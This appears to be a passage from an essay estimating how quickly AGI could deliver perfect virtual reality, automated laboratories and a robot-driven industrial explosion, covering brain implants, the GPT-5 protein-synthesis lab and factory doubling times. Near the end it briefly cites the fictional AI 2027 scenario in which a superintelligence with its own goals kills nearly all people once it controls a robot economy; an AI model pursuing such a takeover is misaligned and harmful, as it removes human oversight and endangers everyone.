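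Implants can be more precise. In 2021 surgeons at Johns Hopkins University reported on eight people who had lost their sense of balance and received electrodes in the canals of one inner ear. Their posture and walking improved, but three lost most of the hearing in that ear. That risk may be acceptable for someone who can barely walk, but hardly for entertainment. The electrodes also replaced only the sense of rotation.

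Taste and smell depend on chemicals. Several laboratories have built devices that imitate the five basic tastes by combining a few substances on the tongue. Smell is harder because people have about 400 types of smell receptor, and nobody has found a small set of odors that can be mixed to make all the others, as red, green and blue light make most colors. A convincing smell device might need hundreds of cartridges and a way to remove each smell quickly.

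In 2023 Brian Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a molecule's smell from its structure. For 53 percent of the new molecules it was tested on, its description was closer to a human panel's average than the typical panel member's was. An AGI might find far better scent mixtures, and people could test each one in seconds. But eating also involves chewing and swallowing, so a convincing virtual meal would need something real in the mouth.

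### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A brain-computer interface could replace all of this equipment. Electrodes read from the brain by picking up the small voltage changes when nearby neurons fire, and software learns what those patterns mean. Electrodes write to the brain by passing a current that makes neurons fire. Writing precisely is much harder, because one electrode can affect hundreds or thousands of neurons, which may have different functions.

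Perfect VR would need to send far more information into the brain than it would need to read out. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that human thought runs at about 10 bits a second or less. In the game of Twenty Questions, for example, a player takes a few seconds to think of one of about a million things, which 20 yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, can identify. The optic nerves alone bring in about a million times as much information each second.

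Reading has therefore come further. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 participants by late January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements, reports that several participants controlled a computer at 8 to 10 bits a second, about as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute. These are Neuralink's own figures, and no regulator has approved its implant.

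Vance's *The Merge* profiles the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who can move a cursor by thinking. In July 2026 the company released a video of another participant steering a powered wheelchair, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), a Chinese analysis. Both kinds of control would be useful in a virtual world, but neither involves putting sensation into the brain.

Writing signals into the nervous system has produced much cruder results. The best come from PRIMA, a retinal implant from the American company Science Corporation. Surgeons place a chip two millimeters wide, with 378 light-sensitive pixels, under the damaged part of the retina. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip in infrared light. In results published in 2025, 38 people with advanced macular degeneration received the implant, 32 completed a year of follow-up, and 26 of those could read noticeably smaller letters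 than before. They see the letters in black and white. PRIMA also needs healthy cells in the rest of the retina and a working optic nerve.

Implants in the visual part of the brain could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. Each electrode makes the person see a spot of light. In an earlier American trial, six blind people received 60 electrodes each, which helped some of them locate objects. In 2025 a Spanish team reported on two blind volunteers with about 100 electrodes each. Recordings from the same electrodes showed whether the person had seen a spot, which could help software adjust the current. Neuralink also plans a vision implant, but according to Tesla Mag, the two studies it lists as open are for controlling devices and for communication.

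Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 84 million per electrode. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. The table shows how long it would take to get from 1,024 to three targets at that rate and at ten times that rate.

| Target | Number | Doublings | Years at the historical rate | Years at ten times that rate |
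|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optic nerve | 1 million | 9.9 | 73 | 7 |
| Nerves for sight, hearing, balance and light touch | 2.3 million | 11.1 | 82 | 8 |
| Every neuron in the brain | 86 billion | 26.3 | 195 | 19 |

A direct connection for VR would need to reach only enough neurons to replace what the senses send. At ten times the historical rate of progress, roughly the speed-up Amodei expects for biology, reaching that many could take less than a decade. But the historical trend is for reading from neurons, mostly in animals, and VR would also require each electrode to affect the right fiber and no others. Software that learns how the brain fills gaps might reduce the number of electrodes needed, but nobody knows by how much.

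More electrodes also mean more damage and heat. The brain is soft and moves slightly with each heartbeat, so stiff electrodes irritate it and scar tissue can form around them. Neuralink uses thin, flexible threads for this reason, but many of Arbaugh's pulled out of his brain within weeks. Neuralink says that after it changed its methods, signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. If each electrode needed ten microwatts, a million would release ten watts inside the skull, half as much heat as the brain produces.

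Surgeons have to open the skull to place such an implant, which risks bleeding and infection. At the end of 2025, Musk predicted high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. The threads would pass through the brain's tough outer membrane without surgeons having to remove part of it. These changes should make operations quicker and safer, but they won't show how the threads affect the brain after twenty years. Regulators would probably want to know that before allowing the surgery for entertainment.

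Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, wants to avoid placing implants in brain tissue. In January 2026, when it announced about 250 million dollars in funding, it said it would connect to neurons through specially designed molecules and communicate with them by ultrasound. It had no human results to report. Ultrasound that passes easily through the skull has a wavelength of a millimeter or more, and a cubic millimeter of the brain's outer layer contains tens of thousands of neurons. The molecules would therefore have to provide most of the precision needed to distinguish neighboring neurons.

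### Robots in the blood, or no body at all

Kurzweil, who expects robots in the brain by the late 2030s, wants to send them through the bloodstream instead of through the skull. The brain's smallest blood vessels pass within a few hundredths of a millimeter of nearly every neuron, so this route would reach neurons throughout the brain without surgery. One robot for every neuron, each a micrometer across, would take up less than a tenth of a milliliter in total.

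It is much less clear whether anyone can build them. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that machines could assemble products molecule by molecule. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that the "fingers" of such a machine would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain machines that build proteins with great precision. Smalley answered that those machines need water and can make only the kinds of material that life makes.

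Another critic, the physicist Richard Jones, accepts that molecular machines are possible but thinks engineers would have to copy biology. Water molecules constantly jostle machines this small, and their surfaces stick together, so tiny versions of ordinary gears and motors would work badly. Proteins are soft and make use of the jostling. If Jones is right, the robots would look more like engineered cells or viruses and would need the same slow safety tests as other medicines.

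In December 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced robots that can swim, measure temperature and follow a simple program. They are about 200 by 300 micrometers. The brain's smallest blood vessels are less than 10 micrometers wide, so a robot that fits inside them would have to be at least twenty times narrower. It would also need to draw power from the blood, exchange messages with the outside, affect a neuron through the vessel wall, and evade the immune system without causing clots. An AGI could design such a robot on a computer, but testing its chemistry and the body's reactions would take many rounds.

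Mind uploading would bypass the body by copying the structure and activity of a brain into software. The copy could then receive any sensation as data. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but he thinks technical and social obstacles will probably keep it from happening within 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

The size of the task supports his view. In 2025 an American project published a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse brain, which contained about 500 million connections between neurons and produced 1.6 million gigabytes of data. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. The map also shows only the wiring, not how strongly each connection works or how it changes with experience. Current methods cut the brain into thin slices, so the original person would have to be dead. More intelligence may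 not settle whether the copy would be the same person or only someone with the same memories.

### Could anyone tell that it was perfect?

A simple test for sight, from UploadVR, is whether people can tell if they are wearing a headset or a pair of safety goggles. Researchers could give each person one or the other many times and count the correct guesses. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that people are right 55 percent of the time, researchers would need about 780 trials. To detect 51 percent, they would need about 19,600. No number of trials could prove that the true rate is exactly 50 percent.

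A result would also apply only to the people, scenes and length of time tested. Someone might be fooled for a minute by a still room but not for an hour in bright sunlight, and regular users learn what to look for. A headset that passed would still have to weigh no more than the goggles.

A device that sends input directly to the brain might make people feel sure that a scene is real without supplying much detail, as dreams do. The device would then pass the test by weakening users' judgment rather than by producing a detailed scene. Researchers would have to check what people could see, for example by asking them to read small print, as well as how convinced they felt.

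Most people may not want perfect virtual reality enough to pay for it. Films and games already hold people's attention for hours on flat screens, and customers often prefer convenience to realism. Meta (2026) designed its new glasses for comfort. They weigh about 100 grams, and the battery and processor are in a separate pocket-sized unit. Engadget's *Meta VR Glasses hands-on* describes them as more portable but less immersive than a headset. Their field of view is much narrower than the Quest 3's, although Meta had already shown a prototype that covered almost the full human field of view.

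How much realism people need depends on what they want to do. A meeting or a concert may need only good sight and sound, which could come within a few years of AGI. Surgeons in training need accurate touch in their hands, but not smell. Someone who wants to ski down a virtual mountain needs to feel speed and balance, which no headset can supply.

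## Could robots and automated laboratories shorten the wait?

Much of the remaining work in fusion, aging research and virtual reality is physical, such as welding steel, testing drugs in animals and making better screens. Optimists argue that an AGI that could do any job on a computer could also control machines, so it would run the experiments and build the factories itself.

How much time this would save depends on the cause of the delay. Queues and idle hours account for some of it, as when a sample sits in a refrigerator over a weekend. Some comes from the amount of work, which more machines can share. The rest is the time that a cell, an alloy or a patient takes to respond. If a project needs several rounds of experiments, each planned from the results of the one before, then

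project time = rounds × (queues + work / machines + response time)

Robots that run around the clock can nearly eliminate the time spent in queues, and enough robots can nearly eliminate the time spent on the work itself. Neither longer hours nor more robots will shorten the response time. Better thinking might shorten it by finding a quicker test, and can also reduce the number of rounds.

### Inside an automated laboratory

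In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes one that the company set up with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm. The goal was to make a protein more cheaply without growing living cells. Chemists do this by adding DNA to the contents of broken-up bacteria, and those contents build the protein that the DNA encodes. The mixture also needs salts, sugars and many other ingredients, whose effects on one another are hard to predict.

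GPT-5, a language model from 2025, proposed the mixtures. A program rejected any mixtures the machines could not make and turned the rest into instructions. In Ginkgo's laboratory, each cart holds one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carries samples between the carts. The machines filled the 384 tiny wells in each plastic plate, kept the plates warm, and measured how brightly each well glowed, since the chosen protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then analyzed the results and designed the next round.

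Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published method.

After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning. The record is also for a single protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, it made only nine in detectable amounts.

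Most mixtures reacted for 20 hours, so six rounds needed only five days of reaction time, about 3 percent of the six months. The rest went to preparing ingredients, running hundreds of plates, fixing problems and waiting for instruments. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because no instrument was free to measure them. With unlimited robots and no queues, the same six rounds might have taken about a week. Some plates reacted for only six hours in an incubator that shook them, so the reaction time could be shortened too.

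Aging research has much less to gain from automation, because robots can't make mice age faster. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test may also answer only part of the question. Researchers may then need to run more rounds of tests.

R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes an automated chemistry system that ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds to improve a step used in making drugs. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent. Human chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got better yields in 11 of them. People still wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and corrected some procedures.

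### The powders that may not have been new

The best-known automated laboratory for materials is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, bake them, and use X-rays to identify the result. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it tried to make.

Other chemists soon disputed this, arguing that many of the products were known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the A-Lab's predictions. Regular and irregular versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the A-Lab's software had not reliably told them apart. *Nature* eventually corrected the paper, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

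The robots did mix and bake powders around the clock, but correctly identifying what they had made was the problem. A laboratory that makes a hundred samples a day needs a way to identify them correctly at the same rate. An AGI should be much better at reading X-ray patterns, but when two materials give nearly the same pattern, someone has to make a different measurement.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams at night, everything stops until a graduate student wakes up and tries to fix it remotely.

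Several companies are building larger versions. Amazon plans to spend up to $100 million on the laboratories of Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts startup, to look for better cooling for data centers, cleaner fuels and other materials. Lila's chief executive told Reuters that the bottleneck for AI in science is "verification in reality" (*Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*). Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded a competitor, Periodic Labs, also wants AI to move from mathematics into the laboratory (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026).

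There is still little evidence that such laboratories speed up useful discoveries. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab*, repeats a claim that researchers with AI discover 44 percent more materials. The same figure was the main finding of a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, and in 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

Another test suggests that finding candidate materials is now easier than working out how to make them. *Material Discovery Bench*, a benchmark created by the startup Discovered Materials, tested seven AI models on finding materials that would carry heat out of computer chips. The models found between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run, based on calculations. Only one material, from the best model, came with a plausible way to make it.

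Radical AI, the company in Rock-Torcivia's article, can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day, or about 9,000 a year. This speed could help greatly with a fusion plant's magnets, because a laboratory can cool a new superconductor and measure it within hours. Quick strength tests could also eliminate most of the 9,000 alloys as materials for the plant's walls, but the best few would still need years in a neutron beam.

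Robots also have to learn new procedures, which today usually requires specialist engineers. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes AI agents that write the missing controls, test them in a simulation and then try them on real equipment. In a demonstration, the agents learned to make tiny light-emitting crystals in 19 robotic stages, though the crystals still had to spend eight hours at 60 °C.

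### Robots that build robots

Supplying the world with power plants and headsets would take factories as well as laboratories. Optimists are counting on an industrial explosion, in which factories and robots build more factories and robots with little human labor.

People would do most of the physical work at first, with AI directing them. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that guides every detail of construction workers' jobs through phones and augmented-reality glasses. They compare the conversion of factories to the Second World War, when car plants switched to making planes and tanks, but expect it to go about five times as fast. In the scenario, the new factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

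Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so a million a month would be 22 times that rate. But the robots would not take much material. A year's output of twelve million, at 70 kilograms each, would weigh less than 1 percent as much as the cars the world makes in a year.

Robots could then gradually replace the human builders. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in size in about a year. Their main reference point is Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 750,000 cars a year. Those cars weigh 1.5 million tons in total, while the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. At the faster extreme, they mention insects, which can double in weeks, and algae, which can double twice a day.

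The comparison with Tesla has a weakness, because a car factory makes cars, not car factories. The factory also depends on steel mills, mines and parts plants, which also weigh a great deal.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) avoids this problem by counting the whole economy. Binder uses US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others and what buildings and machines it owned. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put their output into expansion. He assumes no new technology, and the result is again a doubling time of roughly one year, or well under two years once he allows for construction time.

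An economy with human workers can't grow this fast because extra factories would have nobody to run them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, reinvesting far more would be profitable. Binder calculates that a 30,000-dollar robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid 30 dollars an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Even an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

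*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that robots will get cheaper as factories make more of them. Its example is solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That works out to a price drop of about 27 percent with each doubling of capacity.

The size of a robot economy depends on how fast it doubles and how large it starts. After ten years, an economy that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large, while one that doubles every five years is only four times as large. If the robot economy began at a thousandth the size of today's industry, it would match that size after ten years of yearly doubling. With a five-year doubling time, it would still be less than half a percent as large.

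Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, goes further and considers doubling times of a week. Doubling that fast depends on a later stage in which machines assemble products atom by atom, an idea as uncertain as the medical robots Kurzweil expects in the bloodstream.

### Do shortages raise prices or stop the work?

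An industrial explosion would need far more electricity, transformers, chips and metal. Economists tend to expect a shortage to raise prices, which attracts investment until the shortage ends. Engineers more often expect a delay, because paying double for a transformer doesn't help if every factory is full and a new factory takes three years to build.

Waits for equipment and factories in the mid-2020s support the engineers' view in the short run. A large transformer took two to four years to arrive. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for around 80 gigawatts, about four years of production at its planned 2026 rate. TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona took more than three years from the start of construction to full production.

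Mines are slower still. Those that opened in the 2010s took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production, according to the International Energy Agency. Construction took only about two and a half of those years. Exploration, studies, permits and fundraising took most of the rest, and an AGI could shorten much of that if governments and landowners agreed.

Binder thinks minerals can't prevent an industrial explosion, because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output and even a large rise in its costs would hardly matter. He expects a real shortage only of oil. At today's costs, an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, also concludes that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier.

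When a part is a small share of total costs, a price rise matters less, but a shortage can still hold up production. China makes more than 90 percent of the strongest permanent magnets, which robots use in their motors. After China restricted exports in 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. Laboratories that study superconductivity in stacked sheets of carbon similarly depend on one Japanese institute for crystals, according to Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures*.

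A simple model shows how delays affect growth. Suppose that factories could double every year if each new one started work at once, but each has to wait some years between the investment and its first product. The yearly growth rate g then satisfies

g = 0.69 × e^(−g × delay)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Delay before a new factory produces anything | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
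|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 85-fold |
| 2 years | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 5 years | 3.1 years | 9.5-fold |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 4.6-fold |

The growth figures assume that a steady stream of projects is already under way. Without one, nothing new would open until the first delay had passed.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Growth can still be exponential with delays, and a ten-year delay adds less than four years to the doubling time. But the longer doubling time is enough to reduce a thousandfold expansion to a roughly fivefold one, so the length of the delay is the most important number in the argument.

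Binder also expects growth to start slowly. If AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might hire more people for a while.

Fast growth could hurt fusion in particular. The quickest of the three fusion schedules assumed that builders could double the number of plants every three months. If doubling took a year, the schedule would stretch from nine years to about eleven. Investors would also have less reason to wait. In an economy that doubled every year, money invested in solar panels and factories could grow 16-fold in the four years it took to build one fusion plant. According to the interview with Binder, a fast-growing economy also favors cheap, disposable infrastructure,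 which fusion plants are not.

### What robots can do in 2026

The argument assumes that robots can do most manual work. In early 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compared robots' general dexterity to that of "an extremely drunk person", though surgical robots under human control could already peel a quail's egg without breaking the inner membrane.

By August 2026, according to Binder, robots that had learned from recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unitree, a Chinese company, was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder argues that robots mainly lacked a mind to control them, which AGI would supply. Their bodies were a lesser problem, he says, because people have done delicate work with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s.

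Robots can already be very precise at a single task. Global Times reports on a Chinese robot that stacks sheets of material a few atoms thick at exact angles, a job that usually takes a skilled person with a microscope. The robot made about 100 stacks in roughly 200 hours. In a separate series with a particularly demanding angle, nine of the 16 finished devices the researchers tested became superconducting.

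Plumbing an old building or repairing a machine that has failed in an unexpected way is a different challenge, because no two jobs are alike. Small surprises still matter, as the jammed racks at the A-Lab show. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, since everyone who had done the other 19 tasks could switch to the last one. This works if people can learn that task quickly, but it wouldn't help where the work needed a specific person's permission.

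### Who has to agree

Power plants need permits, clinical trials need volunteers, and factories need neighbors who tolerate them. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American data-center projects that protests had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Residents could still vote against a project even if an AGI wrote a perfect application in minutes.

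Binder thinks refusing to allow the robots would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another state, and if the whole United States refused, China might still allow them. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, in which case a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

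Such competition could lead governments to set up special economic zones, areas where they relax the usual rules to attract industry. In *AI 2027*, both America and China create networks of these zones, where the AI acts as central planner and officials waive bureaucratic requirements.

Shenzhen is the most successful real example. China made it a special economic zone in 1980, and by official figures its economy grew by more than 20 percent a year for four decades, doubling about every three and a half years. Fewer rules were only part of the reason, because Shenzhen could also draw millions of workers from the rest of the country, much as a robot economy could add workers by building more robots.

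Medicine has a less encouraging example. In Próspera, a zone on a Honduran island with its own regulations, a company has sold an experimental gene therapy to people who hope to live longer. Customers didn't have to wait for large trials, but without those trials nobody can tell whether the therapy works. In 2024 Honduras's supreme court ruled that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional, so a country can also take away the freedom it has given a zone.

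Zones with faster approval could speed up fusion more than aging research, because a permit can take longer than the physical work it regulates. A government could approve a fusion site in a week and let builders start, but faster approval would not make a drug's effects on the body appear any sooner.

### Delays that catch mistakes

Some delays exist because people were harmed without them. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries prescribed the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Only 17 of these births occurred in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data for more than a year, until the harm became known.

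Kelsey's year of delay differed from a year in which an application sits unread, because evidence arrived during it. Delays at a factory or a fusion plant can differ in the same way. A month of testing at low power may reveal a bad weld, which a month of waiting for a signature would not.

Automated industry also creates dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory methods may affect biological security. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence with its own goals no longer needs people once it has a robot economy, and it kills nearly all of them in 2030. The story is fiction and doesn't show that this is likely. But as long as factories need human workers, people have some power to stop them, and a slower expansion would leave more time to find out whether the AI in charge can be trusted.

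Waiting can also lead to deaths, especially if a treatment for aging works. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death, but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden defect that would kill one user in 20. Two more years of testing would reveal the defect. Among 100 million people aged 70, about 2 million die each year. The treatment would prevent about half of those deaths, so a two-year wait would lead to about 2 million avoidable deaths. Catching the defect would prevent 500,000 deaths on average, so waiting would do more harm than good.

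For 100 million people aged 30, however, waiting is better. Only about 60,000 of them die each year, so about that many would die during the wait, while it would still save 500,000 lives on average. A regulator could therefore offer the treatment to old people first and use their results to decide when young people should have it.
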